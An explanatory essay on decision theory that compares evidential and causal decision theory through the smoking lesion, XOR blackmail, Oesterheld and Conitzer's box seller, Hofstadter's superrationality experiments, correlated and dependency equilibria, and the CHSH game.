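Suppose that the 500 smokers in the table are exactly the people who feel a strong urge to smoke. Ann feels the urge, so before she decides, she should put her chance of having the lesion at 80%. Abstaining wouldn't lower that chance, because she would still have the urge, and the lesion influences smoking only through the urge. Her chance of cancer is 79.4% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth $207,000 and abstaining is worth $206,000, so EDT now recommends smoking. Statisticians say that the urge screens off the act from the lesion,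 meaning that once Ann knows she has the urge, the act gives her no further information about the lesion.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, another of Schwarz's posts, identifies two assumptions in this argument. One is that the lesion works through desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, in which case the act would give evidence that the desire did not. Ahmed answers that Ann then has to decide whether to *try* to smoke, and trying isn't evidence of the lesion. Schwarz accepts this.

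He is more worried about the assumption that Ann knows her own desires. According to decision theory, she should do what is best given what she wants, and she could do that without being able to say what she wants. In his revised story, a gene gives its carriers cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Ann doesn't carry the gene and would only slightly enjoy a cigarette, but she doesn't know this about herself. Since every carrier smokes, abstaining would indicate that she doesn't have the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. It does require Ann not to notice that she lacks a desire she believes to be overwhelming in those who have it.

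#### Does the defence also empty the opaque box?

If self-knowledge can stop smoking from being evidence of the lesion, it might also stop one-boxing from being evidence of the million. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that Ann's left little finger tickles whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. If she knows this, her choice is no longer evidence about the box, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. Eells thought that sophisticated agents' knowledge of their own beliefs and desires always has the same effect as the tickle, and he called it a metatickle. If he was right, EDT recommends two-boxing, and evidential decision theorists get no free lunch in Newcomb's problem.

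While Ann deliberates, leaning towards one box makes her more confident that it is full, which changes how the options compare and may change how she leans. According to Huttegger, Brian Skyrms showed that Eells's argument doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree, even granting its assumptions. They agree more often in Huttegger's own model of deliberation, but still conflict when, roughly, an agent doubts whether she will do what she decides. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends Huttegger's approach to unstable problems, where settling on one act makes another look better.

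It is hard for Ann to get the metatickle from deliberation early enough. While she is undecided, one-boxing is still evidence that the box is full. Once she is certain that she will two-box, she has already decided, and the probability of a full box given that she one-boxes is undefined because she gives one-boxing zero probability. Schwarz makes this point about smoking, but it applies equally to the boxes. Ann may therefore still have evidential grounds for one-boxing if the predictor has followed her reasoning to its conclusion, since her feelings along the way need not reveal that conclusion to her.

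### Paying for good news

The tickle defence does not help with XOR blackmail, named after the logician's "exclusive or". An honest predictor finds out whether Ann's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. He writes to her only if either the house is clean and she will send him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house is infested and she won't. Ann receives the letter, which explains all this.

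If she pays, the house must be clean and she is out $1,000. If she refuses, it must be infested and she is out $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist pays. Now suppose that one house in a hundred has termites, and compare someone who would pay with someone who would refuse:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| House clean (99%) | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
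| House infested (1%) | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Paying doesn't get rid of termites. A person's willingness to pay only determines whether she gets the letter when the house is clean or when it is infested, and being willing to pay costs her $990 on average. Among people who have received a letter, though, the payers look much better off, since they have lost $1,000 each and the refusers $1,000,000 each. An evidential decision theorist could therefore use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against the refusers.

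Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Ann would pay even with perfect self-knowledge. She may know exactly what she wants, and even that she is about to pay, but refusing would still be terrible news. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse because they see no way for the payment to affect the termites. On LessWrong's page *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, and indeed the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything.

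Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case against EDT that doesn't involve an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. First they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds, erasing his memory in between. Each light is either red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. He now sees a red light, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

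Over 100 tosses of each kind, John sees 180 red lights after tails and 20 after heads if he never pays, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, he sees 189 after tails and 29 after heads, and the chance falls to 86.7%. That small drop is worth far more than a dollar to someone who dreads torture, so EDT recommends paying. But the coin still lands tails 100 times in 200, and paying only adds nine red lights to each group, which makes a red light weaker evidence of torture.

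This is a harder case for EDT than Newcomb's problem because the taunt about riches now counts against EDT. The captors torture payers exactly as often as everyone else, and the payers are poorer. The tickle defence doesn't help, since the evidence is John's choice itself and not any desire behind it. The probabilities depend on how he should reason when he can't tell which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein address that worry with a version where one light is bright and the other dim, so that no two experiences are identical. They grant that EDT might give a different answer if it required a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent has settled on it, but they doubt that this is a good requirement.

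Isaacs and Levinstein contrast John with someone who pays to avoid information in Newcomb's problem. Experimenters will show Ann, who follows EDT, what is in the opaque box unless she gives them $1. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't see them, she will one-box and can expect the million, so she pays the $1. They find this less troubling than John's payment, because her dollar prevents a later choice that she already regards as a mistake, while his doesn't change any later choice that matters.

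### Losing money by ignoring a correlation

Ahmed devised Betting on the Past to show that ignoring correlations can be foolish too. Alice lives in a world where the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. Let *P* be the proposition that the distant past was such as to determine that she takes Bet 2. She must choose one of these bets on *P*:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
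|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether *P* is true or false, and Alice can't affect the distant past, so CDT appears to recommend Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would take Bet 2, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1. As with the deterministic twins, the dominance argument depends on outcomes that can't happen.

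In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz suspects that much of the case's force comes from loose wording. If *P* only means that something in the past makes Alice take Bet 2, she can make it false by taking Bet 1, so CDT agrees that she should take Bet 2. CDT also recommends Bet 2 if the bookmaker settles the bets by watching which one she takes, because the payout then depends on her act. The case challenges CDT only if *P* is purely a claim about the state of the world thousands of years ago. Schwarz thinks it is then Newcomb's problem with the ancient past as the predictor, and that Alice should take Bet 1.

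He is less comfortable with Ahmed's companion case, Betting on the Laws. Alice has strong evidence that a deterministic system of laws is true. She can raise her hand to affirm the system or lower it to deny the system, and she wants to say what is true. Surely she should affirm it. But CDT seems to require her to hold the past fixed. If the past and the laws entail that she lowers her hand, then raising it guarantees that the laws are false and that she has affirmed a falsehood, while lowering it leaves at least a small chance that she is right. If they entail that she raises her hand, then lowering it guarantees that the laws are false and her denial is correct. In both cases CDT favours denying the laws, despite her strong evidence for them.

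Causalists can respond in several ways, but each has drawbacks. Cian Dorr argues that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if Alice had acted differently. A version of CDT built on this idea gives Ahmed's answers in both cases, but Schwarz thinks accepting it means giving up some of the reasons for being a causalist. He is tempted to say that there is no fact about what Alice should do in either case.

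#### A seller who profits from causal decision theorists

Alice loses a dollar, but she might never find such a bet. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that somebody would have a motive to make. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this.

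Whichever box the buyer chooses, it has only a 25% chance of containing money. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the seller's is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = +$0.25. An evidential decision theorist would therefore decline to buy a box.

A causal decision theorist calculates differently. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. A box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. By the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it, although once he has paid he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

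In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer, but he can't bind himself to refuse it. He regards his own future purchase as he would any other event, and he pays the $0.20 because he expects the purchase to lose him $0.25.

| What the buyer does | Buyer's expected result | Seller's expected result |
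|---|---|---|
| Buys a box | −$0.25 | +$0.25 |
| Pays on Monday to avoid the offer | −$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Declines everything | $0 | $0 |

Paying on Monday is a certain loss, which he could have avoided by saying no twice.

#### What a causalist can say about the boxes

Unpredictability would protect the buyer only if it were complete, because a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can still profit by adjusting the prize. People are quite predictable even when it hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer could toss a coin, but under standard CDT he never prefers the coin to the box that looks better. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him reach for a coin.

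A causalist can also reply that choices at different times needn't fit together. She will pay to commit herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's prediction and will two-box afterwards, and few philosophers hold this against her, because in between she loses her influence over what is in the box. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. He disagrees with himself only because he treats the choice he is making now differently from the one he will make tomorrow. A causalist who distrusts arguments that involve several choices still has to deal with the single offer.

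Amending CDT is more promising. Requiring ratifiable choices doesn't help, because none of the buyer's three options on Tuesday is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both look full. Following the policy he would have chosen on Monday avoids the certain loss but changes nothing when there is only one offer. He does better if he doesn't settle on exact probabilities. If he takes seriously both the possibility that box 1 is probably empty and the possibility that box 2 is, and judges each purchase by its worst case, he declines both boxes. He can still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

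Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "devastating" for orthodox CDT. It is certainly awkward for the rule that multiplies payoffs by unconditional probabilities, but it is a weaker objection to the dominance argument for two-boxing. Buying a box doesn't dominate walking away, because a buyer whose box is empty would have been better off keeping his dollar.

### What separates Newcomb's problem from the lesion

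The lesion and the prediction in Newcomb's problem are both in place before Ann acts. The lesion, however, influences her through an urge, and once she has noticed the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. A predictor who works through Ann's reasoning has already reached the same conclusion she will, and she learns what it is by deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction. They hold that a good prediction depends on the output of Ann's decision procedure, whereas the lesion involves no prediction of what she will do. Someone who follows functional decision theory therefore one-boxes and smokes.

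Small changes can turn either puzzle into the other. If the predictor only checked whether Ann was fond of opaque boxes, and she knew she was, she would learn nothing about the million by one-boxing and might as well take the thousand too. If the lesion came from a surgeon who could predict her reasoning and gave it to her only if she was going to smoke, abstaining would be much like one-boxing.

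The termite letter shows that a link through the decision isn't enough. The predictor foresees Ann's answer, but he uses it to decide whether to write to her, and his prediction doesn't affect whether the house has termites. John's choice in one round matches his choice in the other, but it changes only the colour of a light. In Newcomb's problem the prediction determines whether the million is in the box, so Ann's choice is linked to something she wants. A causal decision theorist can agree with all of this and still take both boxes, because she thinks such a link gives Ann no reason to act unless Ann's act has an effect. For everyone else, the reason two people tend to choose alike matters a great deal. A temperament that Ann shares with Ben is like the urge to smoke, because she can notice it before she decides. But if Ben is weighing the same considerations and neither has finished, her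 conclusion still gives her new evidence about his.

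## Strangers who reason alike

Two people can work through the same considerations without sharing an upbringing or source code. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) argues that they need only be rational and know this about each other. If he is right, strangers can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and each do better than if both had defected. He calls this reasoning superrationality.

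### One answer for everyone

Hofstadter compares the prisoner's dilemma to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If the dilemma has a rational answer, he argues, rational players will all reach it, so they should all cooperate. Binmore calls this argument the fallacy of the twins.

The players must also count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on. Hofstadter thinks a player can deal with this apparently endless regress in one step, by noticing that the game looks the same to everyone and asking which choice would be best for her if they all made it.

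Hofstadter would give a player the same advice if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on her desk. Suppose a pupil gets 49 for a division problem, then checks her work and corrects it to 39. She now expects to find 39 in the other pupils' envelopes, but she doesn't think her correction changed what they wrote. Hofstadter says that a player who changes her mind about cooperating likewise revises her expectation about the others' answers without affecting them, so he rejects the charge that he believes in voodoo.

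Strangers who reason alike sometimes do best by choosing at random. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty rational strangers and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies within 48 hours, provided only one of them does. The strangers may not contact each other or agree to share the prize. Since nobody wins if they all reply or all stay silent, Hofstadter would have each of them roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if a chosen number comes up.

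If each replies with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one reply is:

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁹

The chance that exactly one stranger replies is highest when each replies with probability *p* = 1/20, where it equals (19/20)¹⁹, or about 37.7%. Each stranger then has about a 1.9% chance of winning, worth roughly $19 million on average. There is a 35.8% chance that nobody replies and a 26.4% chance that several people do.

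It is hard to see why anyone should obey the die after a bad roll. If Ann's roll means she should stay silent, she can't win by obeying it, whatever the others do. If she replies anyway and the other nineteen obey their dice, she has a 37.7% chance of winning a billion dollars. Hofstadter answers that someone who overrules the die never really decided to follow it, and he suggests that the weak-willed use a button that rolls the die and acts on the result. But Ann's correlation with the others gives her no reason to stay silent after the roll, so even an evidential decision theorist will reply if she sees any chance of being the only one. To stick to the plan, Ann has to press Hofstadter's button or be updateless.

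### Twenty letters

In 1983 Hofstadter sent a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends. Each had to phone in a single choice, which Hofstadter played against those of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. He asked them not to consult anyone, and to try to make as much money as possible rather than to beat the others.

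| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty cooperate | $57 | |
| Nineteen cooperate | $54 | $95 |
| Six cooperate (the actual result) | $15 | $43 |
| Nobody cooperates | | $19 |

Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and only six cooperated. Thanks to those six, each defector made $24 more than if everyone had defected, while each cooperator made $4 less.

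Several defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it when his choice would have no effect on anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose work showed how well cooperation does in repeated dilemmas, defected without hesitation. The cooperators weren't superrational either, judging by the reasons Hofstadter quotes. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, meaning he would rather be cheated than cheat someone else. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to report that he had defected.

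Scott Buresh came closest to what Hofstadter had in mind. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and accurately predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that a defector would earn about three times as much as a cooperator, and defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had used himself to predict the others' temptations but had forgotten that they could do his final calculation too.

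Hofstadter told the friends in his letter that they were all about equally bright, but he didn't tell them that they were all rational and all knew it, and he later wished he had. So the results are better evidence of how clever people play a prisoner's dilemma than of how they would play it under his assumptions.

At the end of the column that explained superrationality to his readers, Hofstadter announced a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and let people claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about it. He calculated that each of them should roll a die with 6,667 sides and send one entry only if a chosen side came up, for an average prize of nearly $520,000. He received over 2,000 postcards and letters. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, but fourteen asked for a googolplex,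 a number with more zeros than anyone could write down, and any one of those fourteen was enough to shrink the prize to practically nothing. Some readers did roll a die and stay out, and a few wrote to tell him.

### Does common rationality provide the correlation?

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, standard game theory also assumes that the players are rational and know this about each other. It concludes that both defect. So expecting rational players to make the same choice doesn't settle which choice they will make, as the fallacy of the twins showed.

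Ann needs a high Δ, not just a likely match, as Sobel's prisoner showed. Δ depends on how sure she already is of the answer. Suppose she is still working out what reason recommends, and believes that she and Ben each have an independent 90% chance of getting the right answer. The table shows the results for one pairing in Hofstadter's game.

| Ann's initial probability that cooperating is the right answer | Δ | Expected value of cooperating | Expected value of defecting |
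|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | $2.46 | $1.72 |
| 10% | 0.39 | $1.50 | $1.44 |
| 1% | 0.07 | $0.50 | $1.40 |
| 0% | 0 | $0.30 | $1.40 |

If Ann is undecided about which choice is right, her own conclusion is strong evidence of Ben's, and an evidential decision theorist in her position cooperates. If she is already certain that defecting is right, her cooperating would only be evidence that she had made a mistake. Ben's mistakes are independent of hers, so Δ is zero and she should defect under either theory. Common rationality therefore correlates their choices only if Ann is uncertain which choice is right. Hofstadter's argument for cooperation assumes players who haven't already accepted the dominance argument, but most of his friends had.

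Hofstadter also relies on a weaker idea, that each of us is typical. After seven phone calls he had five defectors and two cooperators, and he considered extrapolating to fourteen and six, which was the final result. But a group's choices can be predictable without Δ being high.

Suppose Ann begins by treating every possible rate of cooperation in the group as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a sample, the chance that any other player cooperates is two thirds if she cooperates and one third if she defects. Δ is one third, which is too small to favor cooperating in this game, because cooperating is worth $2.00 per pairing and defecting $2.33. Ann learns less from her own choice when she already knows more about how people like her behave. If she has also heard the first seven answers, the two chances become 40% and 30%, and Δ falls to 0.1.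 After *n* answers, Δ is 1/(*n* + 3).

#### When doubt is shared too

Similarity can also make cooperation collapse. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which twenty former classmates sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody is tempted to exploit the others, since a player who presses while the rest hold back gets $100 instead of $1,000. Hofstadter thought players should obviously hold back. Wolf said he would press, even if the other players were all logicians.

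If the other nineteen decide independently, holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if each of them is at least 88.6% likely to hold back, because 0.886¹⁹ is about 0.1. Ann might start with an estimate well above 88.6%. But if she wavers at all, she has reason to think the others are wavering too, which gives her more reason to press, and everyone can follow this reasoning. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and suspects that slow thinkers might do better in Wolf's game than sharp ones.

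### When the other player's move is unknown

A person who cooperates because her choice is evidence about the other player's should stop once she knows what the other player did. Her choice then gives her no new evidence, so Δ is zero. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found something like this pattern in a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some games, according to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters told participants that they had been randomly selected for a bonus group and could see the opponent's move before choosing. Participants cooperated in 37% of games when they didn't know the opponent's move, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 3% when they knew the opponent had defected.

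This pattern seems to violate the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would defect after learning the other player's move, whatever it was, should also defect without learning it. For an evidential decision theorist, the principle fails when her act is evidence about the unknown move, so she can follow the pattern consistently. Shafir and Tversky instead think people often fail to work through each possibility under uncertainty. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing that they can.

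Later experiments make the evidential explanation less convincing. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play 150 rounds against opponents the students didn't know were fictitious. The students cooperated in 19.9% of rounds when told the opponent had defected, in 30.1% when told the opponent had cooperated, and in 35.9% when told nothing. This is a disjunction effect, but students cooperated only about six percentage points more often when told nothing than when told the opponent had cooperated. Correlation can't explain why students cooperated with opponents they knew had already cooperated. From the students' choices and response times, Xin and colleagues infer that uncertainty weakened their considered preference for defecting, and that they leaned towards cooperating from the start unless they knew the opponent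 had defected. Neither mechanism requires a student to treat her own choice as evidence.

The disjunction effect doesn't always appear. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven prisoner's dilemma experiments, and in only four did people defect less when they didn't know the other player's move than they did both when they knew the other had cooperated and when they knew the other had defected. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, also found the effect in a game that wasn't a dilemma. Difficulty reasoning about an unknown move would produce the effect in both kinds of game, so it seems the better explanation for much of it.

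### Voting as evidence of other votes

One of Hofstadter's examples of everyday defection is staying at home on election day because one vote can't make a difference. A superrational voter reasons that many people who share her politics are thinking the same way, so if she votes, they probably will too. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people respond to this sort of evidence.

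They began with a case where acting on it is plainly a mistake. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. According to *Quattrone and Tversky*, Wikisum's student notes on the paper, the experimenters told participants that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type brings more illness and an earlier death. Half heard that people with the healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, and half heard that they tolerate it worse. Participants' tolerance tended to shift in whichever direction suggested a healthier heart. As in the smoking lesion, nobody can get a healthier heart this way. If participants had noticed that they were changing their behavior to get a good result, the result would have been weaker evidence of a healthy heart, which may be why the paper's subtitle mentions self-deception.

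In the voting experiment, participants imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties of four million supporters each and four million independents. Some read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. Each participant controlled only one vote in both versions, but people were more willing to vote when party turnout was decisive, and more likely to think their choice would affect fellow supporters. An objection on Wikisum is that a hypothetical questionnaire may not predict what people do on election day.

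The difference between the two versions matters because extra votes for Ann's party are useful only if the other party doesn't get as many. Suppose Ann knows as much about turnout among her party's supporters as she would from a poll of a thousand of them. By the formula above, Δ is about 0.001, which multiplied by four million supporters comes to about 4,000 extra votes. The same multiplication makes cooperation with very distant reasoners look worthwhile. But if Ann's decision is equally good evidence about her opponents, they get about 4,000 extra votes too.

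Suppose voting costs Ann $10, a win for her party is worth $5,000 to her, and every result between losing by 200,000 votes and winning by 200,000 is equally likely. Each net vote then raises her party's chance of winning by 1 in 400,000, which is worth 1.25 cents to her.

| Δ with her party's supporters | Δ with her opponents | Net votes, including her own | Value to Ann before the $10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
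| 0 | 0 | +1 | $0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | +4,001 | $50.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | +1,001 | $12.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | +1 | $0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.00125 | −999 | −$12.49 |

The last row is plausible. Ann's choice correlates with the choices of people who decide whether to vote the way she does, and that way of deciding may have little to do with her politics. If she votes because she read a philosophical argument for it, and most people who read such arguments support the other party, then by evidential reasoning she should stay at home.

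She may also be wrong about who resembles her. Many people who share her politics never vote, and she may be as much like them as like those who do. If they stay at home from habit, her decision is no evidence about theirs, and she shouldn't count them among the four million. She can't assume, either, that the non-voters her reasoning would bring to the polls support her party. The two field studies in *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us* found that voters overestimate their own party's support among people who don't vote, even when shown poll-based forecasts.

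Even if the correlation favours Ann's party, her gain is a loss for the people who wanted the other party to win. In Hofstadter's game, by contrast, everyone could have had $57. If Δ is 0.001 on both sides of an election, about 8,000 extra people spend $10 each on voting and neither party is any more likely to win.

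## Players who share a random signal

Strangers who reason alike have to guess how strongly their choices are correlated, and they may guess wrong. A shared random signal can give them a correlation whose odds they both know. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that players who act on such a signal can do better than players who choose independently. Economists and causal decision theorists both accept this gain.

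### A mediator in the game of chicken

Ann and Ben are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or dare to drive straight on.

| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | Ann 6, Ben 6 | Ann 2, Ben 7 |
| Ann dares | Ann 7, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

In two of this game's Nash equilibria, one driver dares and the other swerves, but Ann and Ben have no way to settle who dares. In the third, both choose at random. If Ben swerves with probability *q*, Ann expects 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from swerving and 7*q* from daring. These are equal when *q* is 2/3. When both drivers swerve two thirds of the time, each averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash in one game out of nine.

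Now suppose a mediator has three cards. One has both drivers swerving, one has only Ann daring, and one has only Ben daring. He draws a card at random and tells each driver only what that driver should do. Ann knows which cards he has, so she can check whether to obey:

- If he tells her to dare, he must have told Ben to swerve. Daring pays her 7 and swerving 6.
- If he tells her to swerve, he is equally likely to have told Ben to swerve or to dare. Swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

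If Ann expects Ben to obey, she should obey whichever instruction she gets, and the same is true for Ben. Each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never crash.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of acts that passes this check for every player. Whenever the mediator might tell Ann to perform act *a*, no other act *a*′ may be better for her:

Σ P(*b* | *a*) × U(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*) × U(*a*′, *b*)

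The sum runs over Ben's acts *b*, and P(*b* | *a*) is the probability that the mediator told Ben to do *b*, given that the mediator told Ann to do *a*.

The mediator has to speak to the drivers privately. If he showed both of them the card on which they both swerve, each would dare, expecting the other to swerve. A public draw can only choose among the game's Nash equilibria, and no mixture of those gives both drivers more than 14/3. If they toss a coin to decide who dares, each gets an average of 4.5.

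He can raise the drivers' average payoff above 5 by more often drawing the card that tells both to swerve. If he draws it half the time and each of the other two cards a quarter of the time, each driver averages 5.25. A driver told to swerve then has a 2/3 chance that the other will swerve too, so swerving and daring both have an expected payoff of 14/3. If he drew that card any more often, a driver told to swerve would prefer to dare.

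Ann's instruction is evidence about what Ben will do, but she has it before she decides. It works like the urge to smoke in the tickle defence. Once she knows her instruction, her act gives her no further evidence about what Ben will do, so Δ is zero. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore make the same calculation, and both obey the instruction.

### Why a signal can't rescue the prisoner's dilemma

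In the dollar game, Ann gets $1 more by keeping her dollar than by giving it, however likely Ben is to give. If a mediator tells her to give, she may learn something about what Ben will do, but she still does better by disobeying, even if the mediator always tells both players to do the same thing and Ben always obeys.

The same goes for any strictly dominated act. If *a*′ pays Ann more than *a* whatever Ben does, it also pays more on average for any probabilities she assigns to his acts, so no instruction can make *a* worth choosing. In chicken, neither act is dominated, because a driver wants to swerve if the other dares and to dare if the other swerves. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007) notes in *Dependency Equilibria*.

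### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Spohn found it disconcerting that standard theory leaves no room for rational cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and he proposed a different kind of equilibrium. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of acts in which every act that a player might perform has the highest expected value conditional on performing it:

Σ P(*b* | *a*) × U(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*′) × U(*a*′, *b*)

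In a later manuscript, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out that the formula for dependency equilibrium differs from the one for correlated equilibrium by a single prime, in P(*b* | *a*′). Ann's beliefs about Ben stay the same when she considers disobeying a mediator in a correlated equilibrium, but in a dependency equilibrium they vary with the act she is considering, as they do in evidential decision theory.

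In a dependency equilibrium of the dollar game where Ann sometimes gives and sometimes keeps, giving and keeping must be equally good for her, so Δ must be exactly one third. An equilibrium in which both players always give is harder to define, because the probability that Ben gives if Ann keeps is undefined when she is certain to give. Spohn solves this by starting with distributions in which every outcome has nonzero probability and letting them approach certainty that both players give.

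For example, suppose Ann and Ben both give with probability 0.9898, both keep with probability 0.01, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.0001. If Ann gives, Ben almost certainly gives too, so she expects about $2. If she keeps, he gives with a probability of only about 1% (0.0001/0.0101), so she expects about three cents. As the exceptions to mutual giving become rarer in the same pattern, her expected payoffs approach $2 and $0, so mutual giving counts as a dependency equilibrium.

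This works only because the rare exceptions tend to happen together. If each player had an independent 1% chance of keeping, Ann would expect $2.97 from keeping and $1.97 from giving. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable series of distributions exists, so it shows that certain beliefs would support cooperation but gives Ann no reason to hold them.

Many other outcomes also satisfy the definition. Every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is a dependency equilibrium. A combination of acts is also a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, a result that *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends to players who are unsure of each other's values. In chicken, both drivers can therefore swerve every time and get 6 each. But some dependency equilibria are very bad. Suppose two friends want to meet at either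 a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert, and each is sure that, whichever concert they choose, their friend will choose the other. They never meet, and neither can expect to do better by switching concerts.

#### The charge of a causal loop

Spohn had the idea 24 years before he published this paper but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense. Ben's choice could depend on Ann's if he saw hers first, but in a dependency equilibrium each player's choice seems to depend on the other's, which looks like a causal loop. Economists have a similar complaint about players who expect others to choose as they do. Daley and Sadowski, whose work Spohn and colleagues discuss, call this expectation magical thinking and treat it as a cognitive error.

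Spohn replies that correlated choices may have a common cause. The two criminals in the original story committed many crimes together, so they had plenty of time to influence each other's beliefs and desires before the police separated them. Neither has to think that confessing will make the other confess.

A causal decision theorist can accept this history and still defect. By the tickle defence, Ann's choice may tell her nothing more about Ben once she knows her own beliefs and desires. Spohn and colleagues respond by treating Ann's whole state of mind as correlated with Ben's, and assuming that rationality determines what she does in each state. They then ask whether she would expect to do better with a different state of mind. That is a reasonable way to assess what kind of person it is better to be, but it doesn't settle whether Ann, once she has a cooperative state of mind, should keep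 the dollar in her hand. Spohn and colleagues say that she is free to deviate but would be worse off for it, while the causal decision theorist says that she would be a dollar richer.

### Entangled particles and the CHSH game

Players can also get a shared random signal from a pair of particles. In the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, Ann and Ben play as partners. A referee sends each of them a random question, either 0 or 1, and each answers 0 or 1. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the round.

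| Ann's question | Ben's question | They win if their answers are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the same |
| 0 | 1 | the same |
| 1 | 0 | the same |
| 1 | 1 | different |

If each partner settles in advance on one answer for each question, they can win in the first three rows only by giving the same answer to every question, and then they lose in the fourth. So no fixed plan can win more than 75% of rounds on average, and always answering 0 achieves this. Shared coins or dice don't help, because they only let the partners choose a fixed plan at random. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) note in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* that such a mixture can't beat the best plan in it.

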